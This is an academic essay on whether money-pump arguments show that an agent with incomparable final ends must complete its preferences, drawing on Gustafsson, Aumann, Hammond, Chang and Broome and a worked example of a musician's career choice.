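# Whether coherence arguments force an agent with incomparable ends to complete its preferences

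## Incomparable ends and the demand for complete preferences

Expected utility theory is the standard form of decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it wants and believes. It requires complete preferences, meaning that for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. This requirement looks doubtful for an agent with several final ends (things it wants for their own sake), because the agent may have no way to weigh a gain in one against a loss in another. Defenders of the requirement respond with coherence arguments, above all money pumps. A money pump is a series of choices, known in advance, in which an agent's preferences lead it to pay for what it could have kept for free. The defenders argue that gaps in an agent's preferences are irrational if they expose it to such losses.

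The standard example comes from the philosopher Joseph Raz. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), a person must choose between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and they don't seem equally good either.

Suppose the person has two final ends, comfort and music. The law career scores 9 for comfort and 2 for music, and the clarinet career scores 3 and 8. A point of music is worth at least half a point of comfort to her and at most two points, and she has no more exact view than that. She prefers one option to another only if it does at least as well at every rate in that range and better at some. At the lowest rate, law totals 10 and the clarinet 7. At the highest, law totals 13 and the clarinet 19. So she prefers neither. If a higher salary raises law's comfort score from 9 to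 10, law still has the higher total at the lowest rate and the lower total at the highest, so she still prefers neither. She prefers law only once its comfort score reaches 15.

### Preference, indifference and gaps

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes such cases using weak preference and three other relations defined from it. "X ≿ Y" means that X is at least as preferred as Y by the agent.

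- Strict preference, X ≻ Y: X ≿ Y, and not Y ≿ X.
- Indifference, X ∼ Y: X ≿ Y and Y ≿ X.
- A preferential gap, X ∥ Y: neither X ≿ Y nor Y ≿ X.

Completeness then requires that, for all X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X. It rules out only preferential gaps, where neither relation holds.

Gaps and indifference are defined differently, but the difference is much harder to detect in an agent's behavior, since in both cases the agent prefers neither option and may end up with either. Gustafsson illustrates this by taking an agent that satisfies expected utility theory and replacing all its indifference with gaps. The new agent violates Completeness wherever the original was indifferent, yet it is no more exploitable. Unless gaps lead to different behavior in some situation, a dispute about Completeness has no practical significance.

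Indifference and gaps differ in how they respond to small changes. A sweetening of an option A, written A+, is just like A except that it is certainly better in one respect the agent cares about. A souring, A−, is just like A except that it is certainly worse in one such respect. If an agent is indifferent between two options, any sweetening of one makes her prefer it, whereas a gap survives at least some sweetenings. Gustafsson treats this as a stipulation about what "gap" means, and counts a supposed gap that every souring would break as indifference. He also makes the more substantial assumption that if some souring of A leaves its gap with B in place, so does some souring of B. His reason is that a gap involves some perplexity about how the two options compare, and if that perplexity persists through small changes to one option, it should persist through small changes to the other. The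 musician's preferences fit this, since she still has no preference between the clarinet career and law when the clarinet career loses a point of comfort.

All this assumes that a preference is more than a choice. Economists often equate the two. In that usage, the musician reveals a preference for the clarinet when she picks it up, and a single choice can never reveal a gap in her preferences. The debate over Completeness is mostly about preferences as states of mind that explain choices, or as dispositions that show up only across several choices with slightly different options.

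### The small-improvement argument

Leonard Savage hinted at the test with the raised salary in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce presented a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. In 1974 Ronald de Sousa described a woman who could not rank her virtue against $1,000, or against $1,500 when the offer rose. Let A be the law career, A+ the law career with the better salary, and B the clarinet career. In *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, Raleigh gives the argument as follows.

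1. The agent prefers neither A to B nor B to A.
2. A+ ≻ A.
3. The agent does not prefer A+ to B.
4. If A ∼ B, then, since A+ ≻ A, it follows that A+ ≻ B.
5. By 3, A+ ≻ B is false, so A ∼ B is false.
6. By 1 and 5, the agent has no preference between A and B and is not indifferent between them. Completeness fails.

The first three lines describe the agent. The fourth is the only general principle: if two options are equally preferred, anything preferred to one is also preferred to the other.

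The same three options show why one utility number per option cannot represent such an agent. Suppose a function u did so, with X ≿ Y exactly when u(X) ≥ u(Y). The agent prefers neither A nor B, so neither number is larger and u(A) = u(B). Likewise, it prefers neither A+ nor B, so u(A+) = u(B). Hence u(A+) = u(A), which contradicts the preference for the better salary. A weaker condition is that u assigns the higher number to the preferred option wherever the agent has a strict preference. The values u(A) = 1, u(B) = 1.5 and u(A+) = 2 meet this condition, but they also rank B above A and below A+, which the agent does not. They describe a completion, meaning a complete ranking that keeps all the agent's strict preferences and fills its gaps. Here there are five completions: B can come above A+, level with A+, between A+ and A, level with A, or below A.

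Raleigh objects that the argument assumes what a defender of Completeness may want to deny. Line 4 follows from the transitivity of weak preference, the principle that if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z. Transitivity is an axiom of expected utility theory just as Completeness is, and someone could instead keep lines 1 to 3, assume Completeness, and conclude that transitivity fails. Since the agent prefers neither A nor B, Completeness implies that it is indifferent between them. Then A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B, but not A+ ≻ B, which violates transitivity. De Sousa noted that the woman's attitudes in his own example also looked like a breakdown in the transitivity of indifference, but said he would rather call the alternatives incomparable.

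Some versions of the argument seem to avoid transitivity. The philosophers Messerli and Reuter write "x = y" for "x and y are equally good" and then substitute x for y in line 3. Raleigh answers that the sign stands for indifference, not identity, so logic alone does not justify the substitution. A principle that did justify it would entail line 4. Messerli and Reuter also ran an empirical study in which most people's answers to such cases suggested violations of transitivity. One can also reject both directions of the argument by denying that a fully rational agent could have the attitudes in lines 1 to 3. Donald Regan took this view, holding that a rational person in the musician's position should say only that she is uncertain how the careers compare.

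This seems logically right, so a raised salary cannot by itself prove that rational preferences may be incomplete. (Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is the more central of the two principles.) But the coherence arguments still apply to an agent that matches lines 1 to 3, because it violates expected utility theory whichever axiom it breaks, and no utility function represents its preferences. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) have since derived the exact rationality conditions under which arguments of this family reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not show any problem for the possibility of rational choice, and that, if anything, they show one only where the underlying relation is complete.

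### What a gap might be

Most of the philosophical literature is about which option is better, and only derivatively about which one an agent prefers. Writers also use its terms differently. In their edited collection *Value Incommensurability* (2022), Andersson and Herlitz use "incommensurable" for every case in which neither option is determinately better and the two are not determinately equal. Others use the word only for the lack of a common unit of measurement. This is a weaker condition, because things without a common unit can still be compared. For example, the diagonal of a square is longer than its side, though no unit measures both in whole numbers. There are four main accounts of the musician's case.

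On the simplest view, the careers are incomparable, meaning that no positive relation of value holds between them and there is nothing further to find out. Raz thought that some incomparability is part of what we value. A person offered a large sum to leave a spouse for a month typically feels indignant. In Raz's view, this is because people can have that kind of companionship only if they refuse to treat it as exchangeable for money.

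Ruth Chang holds that the careers are comparable, by a fourth relation she calls parity. Her main argument compares the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a line of sculptors, each slightly worse than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. The last sculptor is therefore comparable with Mozart. Chang thinks that a small change in one dimension cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so every sculptor in the line, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart. Since Michelangelo is not more, less or equally creative, she concludes that some other relation must hold between them. Several critics reject this step-by-step reasoning, which resembles the old puzzle about the heap, where no single grain seems to make a difference but enough grains do.

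John Broome argues that apparent incomparability is entirely vagueness. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours from red to purple. Some are definitely redder than the orange, some definitely are not, and the ones in between are borderline cases. He thinks "better than" works the same way, with no options in the middle zone that are definitely neither better, nor worse, nor equal. He once based this on a "collapsing principle": if X is definitely not better than Y, while it is not definite that Y is not better than X, then Y is definitely better than X. He now concedes that the principle has counterexamples, and relies more on the idea that some options in the middle zone compare more favourably than others. Chang replies in the same volume that vagueness is a different kind of difficulty, because stipulation can resolve it.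 We can settle a borderline case of baldness by stipulating that the man counts as bald, but stipulating that law is the better career leaves the musician's question as open as it was.

On the last account, which concerns preference directly, the musician's preferences may be complete, but it is indeterminate which complete ranking she has. Each rate between one half and two gives a complete ranking, and one of these is hers, though there is no fact about which. At every rate in the range, A+ ranks above B or B ranks above A. So if she passes up A+ for B and later gives up B for A, one of the two choices goes against her preferences, even if nobody can say which. (Broome uses the same reasoning about vague betterness.) If her preferences instead have a real gap, neither choice goes against them. Gustafsson (2016), in *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, finds that the money-pump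 argument for transitivity works if rational preferences must be complete and may be indeterminate, but fails if they may be incomplete.

It is not obvious how to tell these four apart by watching the musician choose. The important distinction for the coherence arguments is between the last account and a genuine gap, because only an agent with a genuine gap can choose B over A+ and then A over B without acting against a preference at either step.

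### The axiom at issue

Completeness is one of four axioms from which expected utility theory follows. In the statement below, XpY is a lottery that gives X with probability p and Y otherwise, and all probabilities are strictly between 0 and 1.

- Completeness: X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then XpZ ≻ YpZ for every p.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y and Y ≻ Z, then XpZ ≻ Y for some p, and Y ≻ XqZ for some q.

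If an agent satisfies all four, it ranks lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes by expected utility. Some function u gives each outcome a number, and X ≿ Y exactly when the sum of u(o) × (probability of o) over all outcomes o is at least as great for X as for Y.

Only Completeness is at issue here. The musician can satisfy Transitivity and Independence and still have gaps in her preferences, provided she judges a lottery by its average score at each of her rates. But in Gustafsson's defence of the theory, the arguments for the other axioms depend on Completeness. The money pump for Completeness relies on none of the other three axioms, the one for Transitivity relies on Completeness, the one for Independence relies on both, and the argument for Continuity relies on all the rest. If the argument for Completeness fails, the others lose a premise. The small-improvement argument also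 runs into a circularity, because it uses Transitivity against Completeness, while the usual case for Transitivity assumes Completeness.

People use coherence arguments to support two different claims about Completeness. One is that rationality requires it. Gustafsson defends this claim, and his argument doesn't depend on how often anyone meets a money pump. He argues that if a set of preferences would force an agent into irrationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational in every situation, because an agent's rationality should not depend on its luck. He says he is not trying to show that orderly preferences are useful, or that disorderly ones are likely to do harm.

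The other claim is a prediction that sufficiently capable agents, including advanced artificial ones, will come to have complete preferences. Whether this happens depends heavily on how often money pumps occur and how well the agent can notice its losses. It also requires some process, inside or outside the agent, that changes its preferences in response to those losses. A commenter on the LessWrong post *why not subagents* describes how this can fail. An agent that treats each choice as if it were the only one picks A over B, not knowing that B would have led to an offer of A+, which it prefers to A. It has missed out only in the way that a person misses out on a fortune by not buying what turns out to be the winning lottery ticket. Because the agent never learns of the loss, it has no reason to revise its preferences.

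The claim that incomplete preferences are irrational and the claim that an agent will eventually complete them do not imply each other. An agent might stay irrational indefinitely, and training might fill gaps in an agent's preferences even if those gaps were not irrational.

The first question is whether an agent must fill the gaps in her preferences. If she must, the next is whether the reason for filling them also determines how. The musician could value each point of music at 0.9 points of comfort or at 1.1. Either rate would complete her preferences and keep every strict preference she already has, but she would become a lawyer at 0.9 and a clarinettist at 1.1.

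## Utility without completeness and choice over time (1944–1990)

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who derived expected utility from axioms, had doubts about Completeness. They measured utility using chances. If a person prefers tea to cocoa and cocoa to coffee, they would find the chance of tea, with coffee otherwise, that he likes exactly as much as a sure cup of cocoa. If that chance is 60%, cocoa lies 60% of the way from coffee to tea on his utility scale. The method works only if there is such a chance. In their 1944 book on game theory, they conceded that a person might be unable to say either which of two things he prefers or that he likes them equally. They thought allowing for this might even be more realistic, and described how real a possibility it is as "a question of fact".

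They kept the axiom anyway. Many economists distrusted numerical utility and worked with indifference curves, which join bundles of goods that a consumer likes equally. Von Neumann and Morgenstern replied that indifference curves need Completeness too, and that once one accepts it, numerical utility requires very little more. They thought a theory without Completeness was possible, with a vector of numbers in place of a single utility, but they considered it "more complicated and less satisfactory" and did not develop it. This defends their method against its rivals but gives the person with the cocoa no reason to complete his preferences.

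### Keeping every utility function

Aumann (1962) developed such a theory in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*. He called Completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, and found it hard to accept even as a norm. In his example, a person prefers cocoa to a lottery with a 75% chance of coffee and a 25% chance of tea, and prefers the lottery to cocoa when the chances are reversed, but won't name a break-even point in between. Aumann saw no reason why rationality should require the person to name one. He also doubted that it requires preferences about very complex choices, or about hypothetical choices that a person will never face.

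If the other axioms hold, some utility function still gives the higher expected value to whichever option the person prefers. But any such function describes a completion of his preferences, as the single numbers for the musician's careers did. In a correction to *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the original theorems was false as stated. It holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption. Aumann published another correction in 2019.

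A single function loses the information about where the gaps are. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok solved this in 2004 by keeping a whole set of functions, U. In their theorem, as Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries*, states it:

X ≿ Y if and only if E_X[u] ≥ E_Y[u] for every u in U.

Here E_X[u] is the expected value of u under the lottery X. Preferences have this kind of representation exactly when they are transitive and reflexive (every lottery is at least as preferred as itself) and satisfy Independence and a continuity condition. The 2004 theorem covers outcomes that form a compact metric space. Leonetti proved that the same characterization holds for lotteries with finitely many possible outcomes if the overall set of outcomes is countable, and fails if that set is uncountable.

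Two utility functions are enough to represent the preferences of the musician from the last section. In one, a point of music is worth half a point of comfort, and in the other it is worth two. Suppose the musician has two more options: teaching music, which scores 5 for comfort and 5 for music, and a coin toss between law and the clarinet.

| Option | u₁ (music at ½) | u₂ (music at 2) |
|---|---|---|
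| Law | 10 | 13 |
| Clarinet | 7 | 19 |
| Teaching | 7.5 | 15 |
| Coin toss between law and clarinet | 8.5 | 16 |

The two functions rank every pair of careers in opposite orders, so she has a gap between any two of them. Both rank the coin toss above teaching, so she prefers the toss, even though she prefers neither of its prizes to teaching. The same is true of any lottery between law and the clarinet in which the chance of the clarinet is between one third and five sixths. Including rates between ½ and 2 in U would not change her preferences, because the total at any such rate is a weighted average of the totals in the table.

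Nau (2006), in *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences*, gives a geometric version. Each change of career is an arrow, with the change in comfort on one axis and in music on the other. The musician welcomes a change if it raises her total at both rates, and the arrows for such changes fill a wedge. The changes she would refuse fill the opposite wedge. A move from law to the clarinet is the arrow (−6, +6), which lowers the total by 3 at one rate and raises it by 6 at the other, so it lies in neither wedge. To complete her preferences, she would have to widen the wedge to one of the half-planes that contain it, which would reduce U to a single function. Nau proves the general result for lotteries and lets probabilities vary as well as utilities, so gaps in preference can also come from unsettled beliefs.

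### What the theorems assume

Completeness is one of the hypotheses of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so the theorem cannot prove that an agent's preferences must be complete. The textbook chapter *Risk* points out that anyone who defends expected utility by starting from the theorem must still explain why rationality requires its axioms.

The 2004 result shows that a usable theory survives without Completeness, which removes one possible practical reason for the axiom. In *Coalitional Expected Multi-Utility Theory*, Hara, Ok and Riella (2015) go further and work out what remains of the classical theorem when they drop various combinations of its hypotheses.

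One of their cases bears on Raleigh's suggestion, in reply to the small-improvement argument, that someone could keep Completeness and give up Transitivity. If that person's strict preferences are still transitive, a set U again represents them, but now X ≿ Y if and only if at least one function in U, rather than every function, gives X at least as high an expected value as Y. On this reading of the table, the musician is indifferent between any two of the three careers but still prefers the coin toss to teaching. So, ties aside, the same set of functions can describe either an agent with gaps in its preferences or an agent whose indifference isn't transitive.

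### Maximality and Levi's rule

An agent with several utility functions still needs a rule for choosing. The most permissive candidate is maximality, which Gustafsson calls the Maximization Rule. It allows an agent to choose X if and only if no available option is strictly preferred to X. When law, the clarinet and teaching are all available, the musician may choose any of them.

The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, first for unsettled probabilities in 1974 and later for conflicting values. Under his rule, an option must be best according to at least one admissible utility function, meaning one that the agent has not ruled out. Teaching fails this test. If a point of music is worth r points of comfort, law totals 9 + 2r, the clarinet 3 + 8r and teaching 5 + 5r. Law beats teaching whenever r is below 4/3, and the clarinet beats teaching whenever r is above 2/3. Every value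 of r meets at least one of these conditions, so teaching is never best.

Levi's rule looks right if the musician is undecided about which rate to use, because whichever rate she settled on, she would not become a teacher. The rule looks less compelling if she has no rate and isn't looking for one. She then compares teaching with each alternative, finds that she prefers neither to teaching, and may reasonably ask why it matters that no single rate would put teaching above both.

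Part of the disagreement goes away if gambles are available. She prefers the coin toss to teaching, so once the toss is an option, maximality rules out teaching too. She can presumably toss a coin, but doing so only helps if she then follows the result. If it comes up law, she again has a choice between law and teaching, and again prefers neither.

Levi's rule also depends on which functions count as admissible, and her preferences alone don't settle this. Suppose she could manage an orchestra, with 7 for comfort and 5 for music. At a rate of 1 this totals 12, against 11 for both law and the clarinet. At a rate of ½ law is better, and at a rate of 2 the clarinet is. So the job passes Levi's test if all the rates from ½ to 2 are admissible, and fails if only the two extremes are, although both sets of functions represent the same preferences. Levi dealt with this by requiring that any weighted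 average of admissible functions also be admissible. Maximality needs no such requirement, because it refers only to preferences. (Ties aside, whatever passes Levi's test also satisfies maximality.)

Both rules apply to one menu at a time. The musician's options are again law (A), law with the better salary (A+) and the clarinet (B). If she is offered A+ or B, she may take B, which is best at a rate of 2. If she is offered A in exchange for B the following year, she may accept, because A is best at a rate of ½. She then has A when she could have had A+. Maximality and Levi's rule both allow each choice, so Levi's stricter rule doesn't prevent this outcome.

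### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choice

The economist Robert Strotz raised the general problem in 1955, for people whose preferences change over time. He studied how people discount future benefits. Unless they discount at a constant rate, the plan that looks best today may no longer look best when they have to carry it out.

Suppose a musician with some savings each day counts what she enjoys that day at full value and anything later at half. Today, at node 1, she can pay a fee to lock the savings away until they buy a new instrument, or leave them free. If she leaves them free, then tomorrow, at node 2, she can spend them on an immediate holiday or keep them for the instrument, which arrives the day after. The holiday is worth 6 to her when she has it, and the instrument is worth 10, or 9 if she has paid the fee.

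| Outcome | Value seen from node 1 | Value seen from node 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument | 5 | 5 |
| Instrument less the fee | 4.5 | no longer available |
| Holiday | 3 | 6 |

Myopic choice means treating each choice as if it were the only one. At node 1, the fee gets the musician nothing she couldn't have without it, so she doesn't pay. At node 2, she prefers the holiday and takes it. This is the worst of the three outcomes according to her preferences at node 1. Gustafsson distinguishes myopic choice from naive choice, in which the agent compares all the available plans and starts on the best one without considering whether she will stick to it. A naive musician would leave the savings free, intending to buy the instrument, but would also end up taking the holiday.

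Sophisticated choice means predicting one's later choices and choosing now in light of them. The usual method is backward induction, which starts at the last choice in the tree. At node 2 she would take the holiday, so leaving the savings free amounts to choosing the holiday, which is worth 3 to her at node 1. Paying the fee gets her 4.5, so she pays it. This is in the spirit of Strotz's advice to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow.

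The philosopher Edward McClennen defended a third approach, resolute choice, in a 1990 book. A resolute agent adopts a plan and keeps to it because she adopted it. At node 1, the musician plans to leave the savings free and buy the instrument. At node 2 she buys it, even though she would now rather have the holiday. She gets the instrument without paying a fee, and at node 1 she prefers this to the outcome of either other approach. The obvious worry is that she acts against her preference at node 2.

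Backward induction works because node 2 can be analysed on its own. Gustafsson calls the principle behind this Decision-Tree Separability: whether it is rational to choose an option at a given point depends only on the parts of the tree that can still be reached from there. Resolute choice violates this principle. If the musician had started at node 2 with the same savings and the same two options, she would have taken the holiday. She buys the instrument only because of a plan she made earlier.

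Another worry is that backward induction relies on predictions about what an agent would do after an irrational choice, when it isn't clear that she should still trust her own rationality. Gustafsson avoids relying on such predictions in trees where the recommended choice ends the decisions, as paying the fee does here. Suppose that the musician could reach node 2 without having chosen irrationally. Then she would still be rational there and would take the holiday. Knowing this at node 1, she would be irrational to leave the savings free, which contradicts the supposition. Rationality therefore requires her to pay.

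The three approaches can lead to different results even in a money pump, where the agent's preferences stay fixed. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. In the traditional pump, she starts with Z and pays a penny for each of three swaps, first to Y, then to X, then back to Z. *Risk* shows by backward induction that a sophisticated agent pays a penny for Y, which she prefers to Z, and stops there because she can see that the second swap would lead to the third.

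Gustafsson uses a different decision tree to exploit her. She starts with X, and someone offers to swap it for X−, which is X minus a penny. If she declines, she is offered Y, and if she declines again, Z. She would accept Z at the end, so declining Y means getting Z, and she would accept Y instead. Declining X− therefore means getting Y, and since she prefers X− to Y, she accepts X−. This leaves her a penny worse off than if she had declined every offer. A myopic agent would decline the first two offers and end with Z, and a resolute agent could decline all three and keep X.

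Backward induction starts by predicting what an agent would choose at the last node. If she has a preferential gap between the options there, her choice is unpredictable, and Gustafsson notes that it is then unclear how she should take it into account at earlier nodes.

### Hammond's derivation

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond placed conditions on behavior in decision trees and derived the axioms from them, rather than starting from preferences and asking how an agent should choose. A 2026 forum post, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, has an AI-written summary of his paper of the same name. Hammond called the summary very good. The paper concerns a decision rule that marks one or more options as acceptable at every choice point, and its main conditions are as follows.

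- Consequentialism: if two trees make the same consequences available, acceptable behavior leads to the same consequences in both.
- Consistency: at any point in a tree, the rule accepts the same options as it would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem.
- Unrestricted domain: the rule covers every possible finite decision tree.

Hammond proved that behavior meets these conditions if and only if it maximizes a family of preference rankings that satisfy Independence and a related principle for uncertain events. If the behavior also meets a continuity condition, the agent maximizes expected utility.

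The musician with the savings shows how hard the conditions are to satisfy together. If she could pick any of the three outcomes directly at node 1, she would pick the instrument without the fee. If she is sophisticated, she pays the fee, which violates Consequentialism. If she is resolute, she gets the instrument without the fee, but she violates Consistency because her choice at node 2 differs from the one she would make if her problem began there.

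An agent with a gap has the same difficulty even if her preferences never change. Suppose she can take A+ at node 1 or go on to node 2, where she can take A or B. Maximality permits A+ and B on a single menu of all three, but not A, because she prefers A+ to A. By Consequentialism, she may therefore reach B in the tree but must never end with A. But maximality permits both A and B on a menu of just those two, so by Consistency it must also permit both at node 2. She cannot meet both conditions while she follows maximality, but she could if she always chose by a single completion of her preferences.

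Completeness is already built into Hammond's definitions. He defines "y is weakly preferred to z" to mean that y is acceptable in a choice between the two, and "indifferent" to mean that both are. Since the rule must always accept something, every pair of options counts as ranked or indifferent before he imposes any of the conditions. Hammond nevertheless presents the theorem as an argument for Completeness. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) restates it in terms of regret and lists among its implications that preferences cannot leave consequences incomparable.

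Under this definition the musician's gaps count as indifference, and Hammond's theorem then rules out intransitive indifference. The definition corresponds to the second reading of the set U above, in which "some" replaces "every". A defender of gaps would say that the musician has to take one career or the other, and that being willing to take either doesn't make her indifferent.

A commenter on the 2026 post makes a similar objection. He reads Hammond's result as showing only that an agent's behavior can be represented as if her preferences were complete, whereas the question is whether she should have complete preferences when she compares her options. The post's author agreed with this reading. An agent could meet all of Hammond's conditions by acting on one completion all her life and still have gaps in her preferences.

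The conditions are also open to dispute. Consistency is close to Decision-Tree Separability, which McClennen rejects. Hammond's 2022 version excludes resolute choice, because an agent can revise her plan at every node and her actual behavior depends only on the part of the tree still ahead. Unrestricted domain requires a verdict on every possible tree, including the far-fetched ones for which Aumann thought a person might have no honest answer. Someone who accepts all three conditions has a good reason to choose as though her preferences were complete. If she rejects one, she still needs to be shown how violating it would leave her worse off. The tree with A+, A and B suggests an answer, since she may pass up A+ at node 1 and then take A at node 2, though nothing forces her to.

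## The first money pumps against incomplete preferences (1997–2012)

The simplest money pump against incomplete preferences has the same structure as the tree with A+, A and B. Suppose the musician has an offer from a law firm, and an agency tells her at the start that she can make two swaps. She can exchange the law job for a place in an orchestra at no charge. If she does, she can then swap back, but the agency will take $10,000 a year out of her law salary. If $10,000 a year is worth one point of comfort to her, these are the possible results.

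| Her choices | Result | Total with music at ½ | Total with music at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the law job | Law (A) | 10 | 13 |
| Swap once | Clarinet (B) | 7 | 19 |
| Swap twice | Law less $10,000 (A−) | 9 | 12 |

She prefers A to A− because A has the higher total at both rates. She has gaps between A and B and between B and A−. If she considers the swaps one at a time, maximality allows each one, and she may end up paying $10,000 a year for a job she could have had for free.

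Chang, in her *Introduction* to a 1997 collection on incommensurability, suggested a pump using hot drinks. She is about to enjoy a cup of hot tea when someone offers her coffee for it. The two are incomparable in taste, so the trade may be justified. Before she drinks the coffee, someone offers her tea again, now less hot and less fresh. This tea is also incomparable with the coffee, so she may trade again. She ends up with tea that she considers definitely worse than the cup she started with. Chang calls such a person a "merit pump". She thinks people who traded this way across many kinds of choice would end up with lives "barely worth living".

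How much the musician can lose depends on which swaps the agency charges for. If it charges only when she returns to law, its fees can't reach $30,000 a year in total, because at that point she would prefer the clarinet and stay with it. But if it charges $10,000 for every swap, the two careers get worse in turn, and neither becomes bad enough relative to the other for her to prefer one. Her preferences then allow her to keep paying until she runs out of money.

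Chang was criticizing philosophers who thought that a choice between incomparable options could still be justified, for example by a norm or an act of will. She wasn't arguing that incomplete preferences are irrational. She challenged these philosophers to explain, in a way that wasn't ad hoc, how practical reason stops people from becoming merit pumps. Her other objection, which she considered more serious, was that a reason can justify a choice only in virtue of some comparison between the options.

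Chang's view doesn't obviously escape the pump, because she thinks that hard cases often involve parity, her fourth relation, and parity also survives small changes to one of the options. In 2007 the philosopher Martin Peterson used a money pump against both parity and "clumpy" values. Values are clumpy if they sort options into broad groups, so that a slightly lower salary need not move a career into a different group. Peterson's main premise was that value guides choice, so if neither of two options is better, an agent may choose either, whether they are equal, on a par or in the same clump. This permits both of the musician's swaps. *Clumps and Pumps*, a reply to Peterson, appeared in *Utilitas* in 2012.

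Gustafsson objects that Peterson's argument for permitting the first swap implicitly assumes myopic choice. The musician knows about the second offer, so when she considers the first, she is comparing the law job with a later choice between the clarinet and a worse law job. She may choose the clarinet over law when those are her only options, but it doesn't follow that she may take the swap here.

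### Forcing and non-forcing pumps

A more basic objection is that the musician, even if she is myopic, can refuse either swap without acting against any of her preferences. In 2010 Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza distinguished forcing from non-forcing money pumps. A pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to go along with it at every step, and non-forcing if rationality always permits going along but doesn't require it at one or more steps. An agent who prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X faces a forcing pump, at least in Gustafsson's version, where she pays a penny at the start. Chang's pump is non-forcing at both steps.

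(Gustafsson defines non-forcing pumps by what rationality doesn't prohibit, rather than by what it permits, because he thinks that a gap leaves each option neither permitted nor prohibited. On his view, an agent may choose either of two options between which she is indifferent, but a gap gives her no such permission. He says the difference doesn't matter for the money pumps, since choosing either option is not irrational in both cases.)

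A non-forcing pump is also a poor way to make money. If the musician makes the first swap and refuses the second, the agency has given up an orchestra place for a law job and collected no fee. Whether the agency gains depends on how it values the two jobs. The swap isn't bad for the musician, who likes her new career no less than the one she gave up.

How much this matters depends on which claim about Completeness the pump is meant to support. If the claim is that agents will tend to complete their preferences, a non-forcing pump is still some evidence. Suppose the musician tosses a fair coin whenever she has a gap. She then keeps the law job half the time, ends up with the clarinet a quarter of the time, and pays the $10,000 the remaining quarter. She loses an average of $2,500 a year from each encounter with the agency. An agent that met many such offers would have a reason to change something,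 but it could change how it chooses when it has a gap instead of filling the gap.

The objection is more damaging if the claim is that incomplete preferences are irrational. A musician who makes both swaps has clearly done badly by her own standards, but a defender of incomplete preferences can blame the way she chose. The pump counts against her preferences only if every way of choosing that is consistent with them is flawed.

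In 2012 the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz suggested that a series of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. He represents incomplete preferences by the set of complete rankings among which the agent is undecided. One of the musician's rankings puts the clarinet above both versions of the law job, so the first swap is an improvement by that ranking. Another puts both versions above the clarinet, so the second swap is an improvement by that one. But every ranking puts the law job above the same job with a lower salary, so making both swaps was a mistake by all of them.

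Gustafsson replies that this example also relies on myopic choice. Rabinowicz suggested fixing this by making the musician wrongly confident that she will stay with the clarinet. Gustafsson thinks this version still fails, because nobody can make a whole series of choices at once, so a rule that counts only the series as irrational gives her no guidance at either choice. He concludes that if the series is irrational and her preferences are not, one of the choices must be irrational too.

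His view about which choice is irrational has changed. In 2016 he argued that taking the worse law job is not irrational in itself but makes the earlier swap irrational. On that view, the swap would have been permissible if she had stayed with the clarinet. He now rejects this because he thinks whether a choice is rational shouldn't depend on what the agent does afterwards. In 2022 he argued that the earlier swap is irrational whatever she does next, and used that result to build a forcing money pump.

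### Abraham at the mountain

One could instead say that the musician's first choice gives her a reason to stick with the clarinet. John Broome considered this kind of case several times around 2000. Gustafsson credits him with the general principle that an agent who knows the whole decision tree in advance acts irrationally if she passes up X for a choice between X− and Y and then takes X−. The principle applies even if she would get Y by refusing every offer, so it covers more than swaps that begin with X.

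Broome (2001), in *Are intentions reasons?*, used the biblical story of Abraham. God tells Abraham to take his son Isaac to a mountain and sacrifice him there. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are incommensurable, so that Abraham may either obey or refuse at home (A). He decides to obey and sets out. At the mountain he can still turn back (A−) instead of sacrificing Isaac (B), but turning back is worse than refusing at home would have been, because he has put Isaac through the journey for nothing. If turning back is also incommensurable with the sacrifice, Abraham may do either, so he can end up with A− when he could have had A.

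If Abraham's decision to obey gave him a reason to go through with it, he would have a reason not to turn back. Broome rejects this idea in *Are Intentions Reasons?* with what he calls the bootstrapping objection, which he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Suppose a person has no reason for or against doing something, and just happens to decide to do it. If intentions were reasons, the balance of reasons would now favour doing it, so he ought to do it. It is implausible that he could create an obligation out of nothing. In Abraham's case the result would be worse, since a decision he was free not to make would count in favour of killing his son.

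Broome thinks intentions bind people in a weaker way. Rationality requires a person's intentions and actions to be consistent, so Abraham can't go on intending to sacrifice Isaac while turning back. But he can give up the intention without needing a reason. This explains why people don't simply switch between incommensurable options, since they have to change their minds first. It doesn't explain what would be wrong with changing one's mind at the mountain, so an agent who follows Broome's requirement can still end up with A−.

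Forward induction also gives past choices some authority, since it has an agent deliberate on the assumption that her earlier choices were rational. The musician reasons that giving up the law job can have been rational only if she was going to stay with the clarinet, so she must stay with it. Gustafsson asks why she should now care whether her earlier choice was rational. She can no longer have the law job at full salary, and having given it up is a sunk cost. By Decision-Tree Separability, only the two remaining options matter, and she has a preferential gap between them. Someone who rejects that principle, as McClennen did, can accept forward induction or just tell her to keep to her plan.

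### Keeping the status quo

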